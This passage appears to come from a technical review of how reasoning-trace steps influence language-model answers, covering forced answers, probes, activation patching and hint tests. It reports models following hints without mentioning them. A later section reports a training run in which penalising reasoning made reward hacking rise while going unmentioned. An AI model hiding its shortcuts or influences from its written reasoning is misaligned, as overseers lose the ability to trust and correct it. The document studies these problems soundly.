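These two conditions differ in more than the location of the errors. When the errors came before the boundary, the model was given only the corrupted beginning of the trace, but when they came after it, the model was given an intact beginning followed by a corrupted ending. The experiment therefore did not test whether intact later steps could repair earlier errors. Corrupting only the later text changed the answer in 28% of runs, so that text can affect the answer.

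### Stopping at the boundary

A program could save computation by stopping the reasoning once the answer is settled, but finding that boundary with forced answers takes an extra forward pass for every sentence. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained attention probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal values at the end of recent sentences and predict whether the model has no guess, a temporary guess or its final one. The training labels came from forced answers on MATH-500. The table shows how well the probes located the boundary on other MATH-500 traces.

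| Model | Found the boundary within two sentences | Signalled too early | Median share of tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 92% | 6% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 | 62% | 16% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 2% | 48% |

The headline reduction in text of up to 55% comes partly from Gemma, for which the probe was least reliable. Gemma's answer settles early, so there is more text to cut. Qwen3-14B also reached 55% on one of the other three problem sets, but its reductions on those sets were as low as 13%.

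Larger savings came with some loss of accuracy. With full traces, gpt-oss-20b was 80% accurate on MATH-500. Stopping at the first predicted final guess saved 39% of tokens but lowered accuracy to about 71%. Waiting for five such predictions in a row saved 26% and lowered accuracy to about 78%. On logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6% of tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. The probes still did better than cutting every trace at the same fixed percentage.

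### Steps that are sufficient but not necessary

A model can settle on an answer early and still use the steps that follow, for example to confirm it. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a score designed to detect such steps. The paper distinguishes "and" steps, which the model needs together with the earlier steps, from "or" steps, which provide another route to the same answer. Changing an "or" step may not affect the answer, because the earlier steps already lead to it.

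Their true-thinking score tests each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers altered. Let s be the step, C the earlier steps and y* the model's answer after the full trace. A prime marks altered text:

TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)| + |P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)| )

The alterations add small random amounts to the numbers in a step. If a step has no numbers, the program deletes it. The probabilities come from forcing the model to answer immediately after the step, so later text does not affect them. Because absolute values are used, a step counts whether it raises or lowers the probability of the answer.

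Suppose the 66666 trace had a sixth step: "Check: the number is 419,430, which lies between 2^18 and 2^19, so it has 19 bits." The probabilities of 19 might be as follows. (These are also invented.)

| | Check intact | Check altered | Effect of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 5 intact | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Steps 1 to 5 altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

If we tested the check only in the intact context, it would score 0.02. Averaging the two effects gives 0.31, because the check can support the answer when the other steps fail.

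Zhao and colleagues found that few steps score highly. On AIME problems, steps from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored about 0.03 on average. Only 6.4% scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7. The researchers call steps with little or no effect "decorative".

A step scores above 0.7 only if it has large effects in both the intact context and the altered one. A step that has an effect in only one of them can score at most 0.5, even if it is completely necessary there. The 2.3% figure is therefore not the share of steps that the model uses.

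Because the score relies on forced answers, it is also low for plans the model has not yet carried out. This may partly explain why later steps had higher average scores.

The score was also very low for some self-checking steps, the "aha moments" of the title. About 12% of these steps scored below 0.005 in the DeepSeek model's traces, and 21% did in the traces of Nemotron-1.5B, a smaller model. In one example, the model calculated a side length of 4.14 inches, then recalculated it with a more precise value for the square root of 2 and got 4.14 again.

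Redundancy alone does not explain these scores. When Zhao and colleagues altered the steps before such checks, the model switched to a wrong answer, even though the check often contained enough information to correct it. However, the altered steps contradicted the check, which the original steps did not. The model may have followed the altered steps because there were more of them, so the result does not show that it would ignore a check that found a mistake the model had made itself.

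### Responses likely to succeed from the start

Du and colleagues used rollout curves for the correct answer to compare models and reasoning modes. They call a point in the trace high if its success rate is confidently above 50%, which takes about 32 successes in 50 rollouts. They then sort the curves into six patterns:

- high throughout
- a gradual climb
- a sudden climb, in which one step accounts for at least half the rise
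- a dip followed by a recovery
- high at some point but low at the end
- never high

Turning on thinking mode raised the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that were high throughout from 24% to 61%. With thinking mode off, moving from 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters raised the share from 25% to 39%. Almost all of the increase came from a fall in responses that were never high. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking mode and scale make more problems "effectively solved before the response begins".

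A rollout from the start of the trace is a complete attempt at the problem, so the first value on the curve is the model's success rate with reasoning. A high first value means that the model will probably succeed by reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model could answer without reasoning.

Such a curve can also stay flat when every step is essential, as with the logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly from any point in its trace.

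The comparison between modes is a reason to doubt that the network had solved the problems in advance. Qwen3-1.7B is the same network in both modes, and the clearest difference is that it writes much more reasoning in thinking mode. The size of the increase in the share of responses that were high throughout is also uncertain, because Du and colleagues excluded the 19% of thinking responses with more than 600 steps. If none of those were high throughout, the true share in thinking mode would be about 49% instead of 61%.

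The model was already likely to reach its wrong answer from the first step in only 1 to 3% of wrong responses without thinking mode and 12.4% with thinking mode. In thinking mode, it approached the wrong answer gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%. A single decisive sentence is therefore not the usual pattern on some kinds of curve.

To test whether a model has solved a problem before it starts writing, researchers can ask for a forced answer with no trace. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) did this with 100 addition problems and two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, from different stages of its training. The two versions got 99% and 98% of the problems right without reasoning. Dalton then gave each version traces written by itself and by the other. Forced answers after two-thirds of a trace were correct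 17 to 22% of the time, while answers after a complete trace were correct 89 to 96% of the time.

These models could solve nearly all the problems without writing a trace, but an unfinished trace interfered with their answers. The first forced answer that matches the final one may therefore come long before the answer is stable. A stricter rule would place the boundary at the first point after which every forced answer matches the final one.

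A model's final answer can also depend on the written reasoning even when the model can solve the problem without it. In ten cases, the earlier version had written a trace with a wrong answer to a problem that both versions could answer correctly without reasoning. Given the complete trace, the earlier version repeated the wrong answer in all ten cases and the later version in seven.

### Why later steps may still matter

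Researchers locate the point where the answer is settled only after they know the final answer. A check that finds an error and changes the answer therefore falls before that point, while one that finds nothing tends to fall after it, even if both checks were equally worthwhile when the model began them.

Suppose a model has the correct answer in 90 of 100 traces when it starts its final checks. The checks correct five of the ten wrong answers and make one correct answer wrong. Accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, although only six answers change. Someone studying a single trace would probably find that the checks had no effect, but removing them from all the traces would lower accuracy by four points.

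In the real 66666 trace, the model rechecked the decimal value after it had derived 19. The value was correct, so the check changed nothing. In a rollout with an arithmetic mistake, the same check might have changed the answer.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of how the steps in a trace support or contradict each other, provides some evidence that checks correct mistakes. When models rechecked a step and explicitly corrected it, step accuracy rose from 64% to 84%. The models used 20% of the corrected steps to derive a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the original steps. These figures are observational and do not come from an experiment that removed the checks.

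Repeated information can also serve as a backup. Dalton blocked the later version's attention to sentences that used a carried digit, which caused little more disruption than blocking random sentences. Also blocking the preceding sentence, where the model usually calculated the carry, caused clearly more disruption than blocking random pairs of sentences. The model could apparently recover the carry from either place.

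Scalena and colleagues add that the text after the boundary may affect the model's confidence or help it answer follow-up questions, neither of which their experiment measured. Dalton warns that training models to write shorter traces could remove opportunities to check their work and recover from errors, even if their accuracy on ordinary problems does not fall. To detect this loss, Dalton suggests testing whether these models can still answer correctly when an intermediate result is missing or wrong.

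## Checking text-based attributions against judges and activations

Tests that edit, delete or resample text compare a model's outputs with one another. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, objected that such tests show only whether the outputs are consistent, not how the network produced them. Researchers have since compared text-based scores with the judgments of other language models and with the network's internal values, or activations.

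### The output-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank accept that an explanation must be consistent with the answer to be faithful, but argue that consistency is not enough. A model could use different parts of the network to produce its answer and its explanation and the two could still agree, or it could use the same parts for both and the two could contradict each other.

The objection is strongest for explanations written after the answer, because they cannot have influenced it. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so it can. If editing the trace changes the answer, the text has an effect, but this doesn't show how the network used the original text.

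Parcalabescu and Frank compared existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The tests often gave conflicting results. On one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of Mistral-7B's traces rated faithful ranged from 4% to 67% across the four tests from Lanham and colleagues. Some of these differences come from the scoring rules. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, almost never changed its answer after an edit, so it scored 0% on three of the tests and 100% on paraphrasing, where an unchanged answer counts as faithful.

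Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares which words of the question influence the answer with which words influence the explanation. It estimates a Shapley value φ_j for each input token j, then divides by the total so that the two sets of values are comparable:

r_j = φ_j / Σ |φ_i|, where the sum runs over all input tokens i

When an output has several tokens, the method averages r_j over them. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the averages for the answer and those for the explanation, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the 66666 problem, the score would be high if the digits had the most influence on both the answer and the trace, and low if the digits influenced the trace but some other word determined the answer.

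Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP also measures self-consistency, but is closer to the model's internal processing because it measures how much each input token contributes to the output. It also works without edited text. Still, a high score can mean little. Of the 11 models, GPT-2 had the highest CC-SHAP score for traces on a common-sense task where it was no more accurate than guessing. The measure also attributes outputs to words in the question rather than steps in the trace.

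### Two replies

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, accept the self-consistency interpretation and apply it on a larger scale. They compared more than 85,000 answers by two Llama models with explanations written afterwards. Explanations of correct answers were no more consistent than explanations of wrong ones; the average rank correlations differed by at most about 0.01.

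The consistency score depended heavily on the attribution method. On one set of common-sense questions, the larger model's average rank correlation was 0.18 with word masking and 0.42 with gradients. Training the models to write more consistent explanations improved the score for the attribution method used in training, but not for the other.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested faithfulness metrics in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, using explanations whose faithfulness they could control. They made two versions of a model that answer "no" to "Is Rihanna a singer?" for different reasons. The first was given the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and the second that she is a lawyer. An explanation that mentions research is therefore faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A good metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score.

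All seven metrics, including CC-SHAP and the four tests from Lanham and colleagues, often failed to beat a random baseline. Metrics based on changes in probability did better than those that gave only a yes or no. Yes-or-no scores tie more often, and the published formula counts a tie as a failure, which may explain part of the difference.

This is a serious problem for measuring faithfulness with these metrics, but less so for step attribution. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava supplied the false facts in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves. If a model uses whichever of the two explanations it is given, its answer depends on that explanation, so a test of dependence should give both a high score.

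### Judging importance from the text

Du and colleagues tested whether language model judges could identify important steps by reading the text, without any experiment. Each judge received the question, the correct answer, the whole response and one step, and estimated the step's self-advantage on a scale from −1 to 1. Du and colleagues then checked whether the judges gave the highest scores to the steps they had found to be consequential using rollouts.

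They scored the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of selected steps that are consequential, and recall is the share of consequential steps that are selected. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of steps that are consequential, which was 0.018 for Qwen3-1.7B without thinking mode.

The best of four judges, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, and smaller judges did worse. Judges of every size gave results close to chance when asked for the probability of the final answer before and after the step, instead of the change in that probability.

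Even an excellent judge could not score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts. Du and colleagues estimated a noise ceiling by ranking the steps with half of the rollouts and checking the ranking against labels from the other half. This gave a score of about 0.6, nine times the best judge's score.

They also trained critics, which are language models with an added output that predicts the probability of the final answer. The difference between a critic's predictions before and after a step gives its estimate of self-advantage. The critics did much better on responses with a wrong final answer:

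| | Correct responses | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Critics, area under the curve | 0.065 to 0.10 | 0.28 to 0.30 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.51 to 0.64 | About 0.6 |
| Critics, precision among the top 0.5% of steps | 0.08 to 0.16 | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| Noise ceiling for that precision | 0.72 | 0.61 to 0.62 |

The critics' advantage on incorrect responses may come partly from picking the step that states the final answer, which is easy to recognise and is often the consequential step in those responses. Du and colleagues also suggest that obvious mistakes are easier to spot than the steps that lead to a correct solution.

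Larger critics were hardly better than small ones, which suggests that reading ability was not the main limit. A step's self-advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which the trace doesn't show. For example, someone reading "20 minus 1 is 19" cannot tell whether the model would have reached 19 anyway.

### Removing steps in different orders

Nikankin and colleagues compared a judge with a measure taken from inside the model. They looked for the smallest set of steps that still led to the correct answer. Their program started from a trace without steps that give the answer away and tried removing one step at a time. It left a step out only if at least four of five sampled answers were still correct and the model still assigned the remaining text a reasonably high probability.

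The order of removal matters because removing one step can make another indispensable. A better order should leave fewer steps. Three orders were tested on five models. For the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the trace and ranked the steps by importance. The second used gradients to measure how much a small change in the internal representation of each step's words would affect the probability of later steps. The third was random.

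| Order of removal | Steps left, HARP | Steps left, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's ranking | 32% to 41% | 31% to 43% |
| Random | 24% to 32% | 22% to 33% |
| Gradient ranking | 23% to 28% | 18% to 31% |

HARP is a set of competition mathematics problems. The ranges cover the five models. The gradient ranking left the fewest steps in nine of ten comparisons, but it beat a random order by only 2 to 4 percentage points. The judge's ranking did worse than the random order in all ten.

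The judge may have kept steps that the argument needs but the model does not. A mathematician would keep the line that calculates an intermediate result, but the model might be able to do that calculation without writing it down. The random order also had an advantage because it could try removing every step, whereas the other two began by discarding whole groups.

### Predicting importance from activations

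Nikankin and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that use the model's activations at a step to predict whether the step is important. The probes were at least about 80% accurate on sets with equal numbers of important and removable steps, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini was at most about 60% accurate, even with the full trace.

A model processes text from left to right, so its activations at a step don't depend on later steps. The probes could therefore predict how important a step was before the model had written the steps that would use it. Without the preceding text, their accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points.

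The labels came from the gradient ranking, which also uses the model's internals, so the probes might have learned to reproduce that ranking. To check, Nikankin and colleagues trained new probes on labels from the random removal order. These probes were 75% to 83% accurate, so the gradient ranking cannot explain the result.

The task was easier than finding important steps in an ordinary trace. The labels covered only the clearest cases, leaving out 40% to 53% of the steps examined. The researchers also split the data by step rather than by problem, so a probe could be trained and tested on steps from the same trace. If important steps were as rare as in Du and colleagues' data, about 18 in 1,000, a probe with 80% accuracy would correctly flag about 14 of them and wrongly flag about 196 other steps.

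The judge also had a harder task than the comparison suggests. It was told to call a step removable only if every later sentence would still have logical support (validity), but the labels recorded whether the model could still answer correctly without the step (dependence). Even a judge that followed its instructions perfectly would therefore disagree with some of the labels.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that activations contain more information about a step's importance than the text does. However, probes worked equally well on the activations of a different model reading the same trace. That model had access only to the text, so the text must contain much of the information the probes used. The gap between probes and judges is better evidence that a trained probe can extract information that a prompted judge misses. A successful probe also doesn't show that the original model uses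 this information when it answers.

### Patching a stated step

Activation patching changes the model's internal values directly. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used it on a task where they could predict exactly what answer the patch should produce. The prompt lists facts about made-up names, and the question requires a chain of two to six lookups, or hops. The model writes the result of each hop as a numbered step before it answers.

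For example, suppose the prompt says that the tutor of Zib is Korp, the neighbour of Korp is Vant, and the neighbour of Dorl is Lusk. The question asks for the neighbour of Zib's tutor. (These names are invented for illustration.)

| | Original run | Counterfactual run | Patched run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zib's tutor, according to the prompt | Korp | Dorl | Korp |
| Name written in step 1 | Korp | Dorl | Korp |
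| Source of the internal values at that name | Original run | Counterfactual run | Counterfactual run, from one layer onward |
| Answer | Vant | Lusk | Lusk, if the model uses the patched values |

The procedure has four steps:

1. Change one fact in the prompt, run the model and find the tokens where it writes the new name.
2. Save the residual stream at those tokens in one layer. The residual stream is the set of values that each layer reads and adds to.
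3. Run the original prompt and trace up to the end of the same step, replacing the values at the original name with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue by greedy decoding, and check whether it gives the predicted answer.

A patch could disrupt the model and change its answer for that reason alone. Requiring one particular new answer makes this much less likely to count as a success. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers:

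| Intervention | Answers that switched to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Patch at the step, layer 4 | 78.3% |
| Patch at the step, layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Same values at a random position, layer 8 | 11.3% |
| Patch at the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patch after the answer | 0% |
| Edit the name in the text | 88.2% |

In another control, the patch inserted a name from an unrelated problem, and the model gave that name as its answer in 1% to 15% of cases. Inserting the values at random positions also sometimes produced the predicted answer, but most of the effect depends on patching the right words.

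Patching had no effect from layer 20 onward. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane suggest that the later text takes the name from the early and middle layers, so changing it after those layers is too late.

### Do text edits overstate dependence?

On the same cases, the text edit alone produced the predicted answer 111 times and the patch alone did so 14 times, a gap of 11.4 percentage points. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the written steps, because the model may reread the altered text and follow it. They recommend treating text-edit results as upper bounds.

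Several of the paper's results suggest instead that patching misses some of the dependence. Patching the fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time, even though the fact was made up and the model had no other source for it. Patching at the step worked about 93% as often as that (the paper reports 96%). If patching failed equally often in both places, correcting for the failures would remove the whole gap.

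The two interventions are also more alike than they seem, because both change the internal values at a word's position, and later tokens have access to the word only through those values. Editing the word changes the values in every layer, while the patch changes them only from the chosen layer upward, so the model can still get the original name from the layers below. Some of the original name may also remain when the two names have different numbers of tokens, because the patch covers only part of the longer one.

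The results by number of hops fit this explanation. The patch worked in 75% to 79% of cases at every length, while the gap between text edits and patching fell from 20.2 points at two hops to 6.6 at six. Text edits must therefore have worked in at least 95% of two-hop cases and about 82% to 86% of six-hop cases, so the gap narrowed because they became less effective. If patching fails at a steady rate, the gap should be largest where almost every answer depends on the step, as seems to be the case at two hops.

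The data do not rule out that text edits somewhat overstate a step's influence. But a patch in one layer is closer to a partial text edit than to an independent check. Patches and text edits both insert a new value and test whether the model follows it, so neither can rule out that the model originally had another way to reach the same answer.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its written steps by both measures. The patch worked in 54.8% of cases and the text edit in 67.6%. The patch's success rate fell from 68.4% at two hops to 29.7% at six, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the model's written steps matter less as problems get harder.

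Mistakes in the later lookups could explain part of this fall. A response counts as a failure if it misses the predicted answer, even when the model used the patched name and then looked up the next fact incorrectly. Qwen3-1.7B gave a correct, properly formatted response to only 120 of the 250 original problems, compared with 224 for the larger model. The evidence is also limited to two models from one family and to looking up listed facts, which is much simpler than solving a mathematics problem.

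### Changing the parameters instead of the text

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, avoid a different weakness of text edits, which is that the later steps, whether kept or rewritten, can make up for the change. They leave the text alone and change the network's parameters:

1. Cut the trace just before the step and record the model's forced answer, a_n.
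2. Train a copy of the model to make the step improbable at that point, with a penalty for changing its predictions on other traces.
3. Give both models the same partial trace and compare the average log probability of a_n per token.

The interventional step credit is the size of the change:

c_n = |ℓ_original(a_n) − ℓ_altered(a_n)|

The network may have begun the computation behind a step before writing it. If suppressing the step also changes the answer's probability, the step and the answer probably share some of that computation.

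Neither model reads the step, so the score cannot measure the effect of the step's text. In the 66666 trace, the model would most likely answer 20 if forced to answer just before step 3, and step 3 then leads it to 19. If training the copy not to write about the leading zero did not change its probability of answering 20, step 3 would score zero even though it corrected the answer.

Li and colleagues tested the scores by deleting steps from 50 correct traces, starting with the lowest-scoring steps. This generally preserved accuracy better than choosing steps by attention or by the entropy of the model's predictions, especially when they deleted many steps. The test uses text deletion, so it is reasonably independent of how they calculated the scores.

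Suppressing a high-scoring step also changed the model's answers more often than suppressing a low-scoring one. This result is less informative, because a high score already means that the same training changed the answer's probability. The altered models were about equally accurate on unrelated questions whether the suppressed step had a high or low score, so general damage to the model does not explain the difference.

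Each score requires a separate training run, so Li and colleagues trained another language model to predict from the text whether a step's score would be in the top 40%. They used these predictions to train models to reason more briefly, which cut average response length by up to 62% with higher average accuracy on mathematics. That training also rewarded short responses directly, so the reduction in length doesn't show that the scores identify the right steps.

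### Removing features shared with a direct answer

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model uses the same internal concepts when it answers directly as when it reasons first. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses the model's activations as a combination of a few features, each ideally corresponding to one concept.

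One activation-based test runs the model on a question with and without its trace and finds the features active at the answer position in both runs. It then subtracts those shared features from the activations in the run without the trace and measures the fall in the answer's probability, Δp. The test covered five models and four question sets, and included only cases where the model gave the same answer in both runs.

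Removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability substantially, while removing the same number of randomly chosen other features had almost no effect. The effect was usually strongest in the middle to late layers. The degree of overlap only weakly predicted the size of the effect. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median Δp about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This supports Parcalabescu and Frank's distinction inside the network as well, since two runs can have similar activations even when the shared part has little effect on the answer.

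A large Δp can occur even if the trace doesn't reflect the model's reasoning. Both runs end in the same answer, so some of the features they share may represent only that answer, and removing them would lower its probability whatever the trace contained. The test also covers only the answer position, so it cannot show how much each step contributed.

In a case study, Wang and colleagues compared short descriptions of the features with the written reasoning. Some of the shared concepts that affected the answer did not appear in the trace. A method that scores only the written steps cannot attribute the answer to these concepts.

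## Influences the trace leaves out and the model's own account of them

Scores for written steps don't measure influences that the model never wrote down. Suppose the prompt for the 66666 problem also contains the sentence "A professor thinks the answer is 20." The model writes that five digits of four bits each make 20, and answers 20. Deleting or resampling the model's sentences may show which of them the answer depends on. But the professor's opinion is in the prompt for both versions in every comparison, so none of these scores measures its effect. Methods that also score the prompt, such as AttriCoT, could detect that effect, but they would still miss a habit from training, such as a preference for certain answer positions, because there is no text to remove.

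### Hint tests

Researchers have studied influences that the trace leaves out mainly by deliberately adding one to the prompt. In a hint test, they ask a question with and without a suggested answer. When the model switches to the suggested answer, they check whether its trace mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that models often follow hints without mentioning them. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) extended this work to models trained to reason at length.

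A hint can also make the written steps look unimportant. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, 100 accounts of personal conflicts and asked whether the author of each was in the wrong. They chose accounts whose readers strongly agreed that the author was in the wrong, then added a hint that suggested the opposite. With the hint, the share of answers that matched it rose from 37% to 95%, and the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. In one hinted trace, almost every rollout reached the same answer from every point, so each step had a self-advantage of about zero.

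The reasoning may still have affected the answer despite these scores. Every rollout began with the hint in the prompt, so the model could reach the suggested answer by different reasoning each time. To find out what the reasoning text contributes, researchers have to remove the hint and keep the text.

### Moving a trace to a prompt without the hint

Macar and colleagues did this with a method they call transplant resampling:

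1. Ask R1-Distill-Qwen-14B each MMLU question 100 times with a hint that favours a wrong answer, and 100 times without it.
2. Keep the questions on which the hint raised the share of that answer by more than 10 percentage points. They used 40 of these.
3. For each question, pick one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.
4. Copy the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint and sample 100 continuations. Repeat with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

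The hinted answer became more common as more of the trace was copied. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. The model also did not immediately reject the copied reasoning, which it might have done if the hint had produced obvious errors in it.

Macar and colleagues describe this as "nudged reasoning". On their account, the hint slightly changes many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to recheck a result, and the effects accumulate. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint. Step attribution works poorly for this kind of influence because there is no sentence to score when the model skips a check. In the 66666 problem, the professor's opinion might work simply by making the model less likely to write "Wait, the leading 6 is 0110." Methods that look for jumps may also miss a gradual rise or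 credit it to one step.

The rising curve is weaker evidence about the hint than it seems, because each trace was chosen for ending in the hinted answer. Copying nearly all of a trace will usually make its answer more likely, whatever led the model to write it. Some of these traces might have occurred without the hint. For example, if a model gives an answer in 30% of traces without a hint and 45% with one, up to two-thirds of the hinted traces that end in that answer could have done so anyway. A useful control would transplant traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. The drop in "Wait" does not have this problem, because it comes from comparing all the traces written with hints to all those written without.

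### Names on a résumé

A trace can leave out influences other than deliberate hints, such as a job candidate's apparent ethnicity or gender. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They changed only the name on the résumé, which suggested a Black or white man or woman. Traces in experiments of this kind almost never mention ethnicity or gender.

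Researchers generated 500 traces for each version of eight résumés, resampled once from every sentence, and sorted each résumé's sentences into 32 groups by meaning. A single rollout gives little information about one sentence's effect, but averaging over a group gives a usable estimate of how that kind of sentence changes the decision. For instance, remarks that the candidate was overqualified strongly shifted the decision towards rejection.

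Earlier research had found the largest difference between Black women and white men. Kinds of sentence that appeared more often for one of these candidates tended to push the decision in the direction of that bias, but the correlation was 0.25, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation. In a separate regression, the presence or absence of different kinds of sentence accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision. That figure is probably less reliable, because a regression can also attribute an effect to sentences that merely announce the decision. Macar and colleagues give the example of "Therefore, the answer is no", which accompanies rejection 99% of the time but has almost no effect of its own.

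### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argued in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (December 2025) that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A trace compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it always leaves something out. They call a trace that omits the hint incomplete, and use "unfaithful" only for one that does not match the computation behind the answer.

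Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result that models often follow a hint without mentioning it. They used three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and black squares that marked the correct options in worked examples and the suggested option in the question. A language model judged that, in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 80% of the traces that switched to the hinted answer did not mention the hint. This judge was poor at classifying individual traces. Only 36% of the traces it flagged as mentioning the hint actually mentioned it, and it found only 31% of the traces that did. The two kinds of error nearly cancel, so the overall rate may be about right. Zaman and Srivastava reached the same conclusions when they repeated their next two tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words.

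The first of these tests replaced the whole trace with an ellipsis and left the hint in place. If the answer changed, the hint alone had not been enough to produce it. In many settings, the answer changed for more than 20% of the traces that the hint test had classed as unfaithful, and in one setting it changed for 60%. The second test trained the model to make a single step improbable, then had it answer without a trace. In Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that could be tested contained a step for which this training changed the answer. A trace needs only one such step to pass, so traces with more steps have more chances to pass.

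Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the probability that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the probability with 16 traces reached about 0.9 for one model but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. It hardly rose for the other kinds of hint. They take the increase as evidence that the traces were incomplete. But the probability rises with k whenever a trace has any chance of mentioning the hint. If each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 traces will include at least one mention about 90% of the time. The other 87% of traces could still be incomplete or unfaithful.

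### Separating the two routes

Their strongest argument uses mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a hint into a direct part and a part that passes through the trace. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the trace written without the hint, c_h the trace written with it, and p the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

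For the 66666 problem with the professor's opinion, the probabilities might be as follows. (These numbers are invented.)

| Hint in the prompt | Trace | Probability of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
| Yes | Written without the hint | 0.25 |
| No | Written with the hint | 0.60 |

The direct effect is 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.50, so most of the hint's influence would pass through the written reasoning.

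When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three question sets, even though the traces did not mention the hint. Whether the direct or indirect effect was larger depended on the model and the questions. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata, which states the answer outright, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares.

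An indirect effect can arise just because the answer appears near the end of the trace. Copying "so the answer is 20" into a prompt without the hint will make 20 more probable even if the rest of the reasoning had no effect. Transplant resampling is more informative here because Macar and colleagues copied the trace one sentence at a time and saw the effect build up as they added sentences.

One larger model, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, gave a different result. The indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative on both question sets tested, meaning that traces written with the hint made the hinted answer less probable when moved to a prompt without it. The hint must therefore have caused the model's switch to the hinted answer by a more direct route, and scoring the steps would be misleading about why it switched.

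Both groups find that a hint can affect an answer through a trace that does not mention it, and neither regards such traces as mere rationalizations. Macar and colleagues still call these traces unfaithful because they leave out information that affected the answer. Zaman and Srivastava say that the omission alone does not prove unfaithfulness, and that hint tests measure whether a model reports a known influence. The dispute is partly about how to define unfaithfulness, but under either definition, someone who reads only the trace cannot tell that the professor's opinion changed the answer.

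### When training discourages mention

Training can also make models less likely to write down an influence. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) also applied to the written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of it in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

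If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how often the model took shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training signal, words about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. A researcher scoring steps in the later traces would more often find none about the shortcut, even where it determined the result.

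### Asking the model what its answer depended on

If the trace leaves out an influence, the model might still report it when asked. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Did the Model Use That?* by adding information, such as a user's suggested answer, to a question and having the model finish with a line stating what it had relied on. The model should name the suggestion if its answer depended on it, and otherwise write "none".

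To check the statement, they removed the suggestion and sampled four new answers, which they call counterfactual answers. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model's original answer matched it and at most one of the new answers did. They counted it as non-influential if the original answer did not match it, or if at least three of the new answers did. They left out cases where the original answer and exactly two of the new answers matched the suggestion.

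Suppose a user suggests that 66666 has 19 bits, and the model answers 19. The right statement depends on what the model answers without the suggestion:

| Four answers without the suggestion | Matches | Label | Correct statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19, 19, 20, 19 | 3 | Non-influential | None |
| 20, 20, 19, 20 | 1 | Influential | The user's suggestion |
| 19, 20, 20, 19 | 2 | Unscored | |

The answer agrees with the suggestion in every row. In the first row, the model would probably have answered 19 without the suggestion, so its answer gives the user some independent support. In the second row, the answer mostly repeats what the user said.

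A label based on four samples is noisy when the model is unsure. If the model reaches 19 in 65% of attempts without help, the suggestion will count as non-influential 56% of the time and influential 13% of the time, with the rest unscored. The test also measures only changes in the answer, so a suggestion that makes the model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway counts as non-influential.

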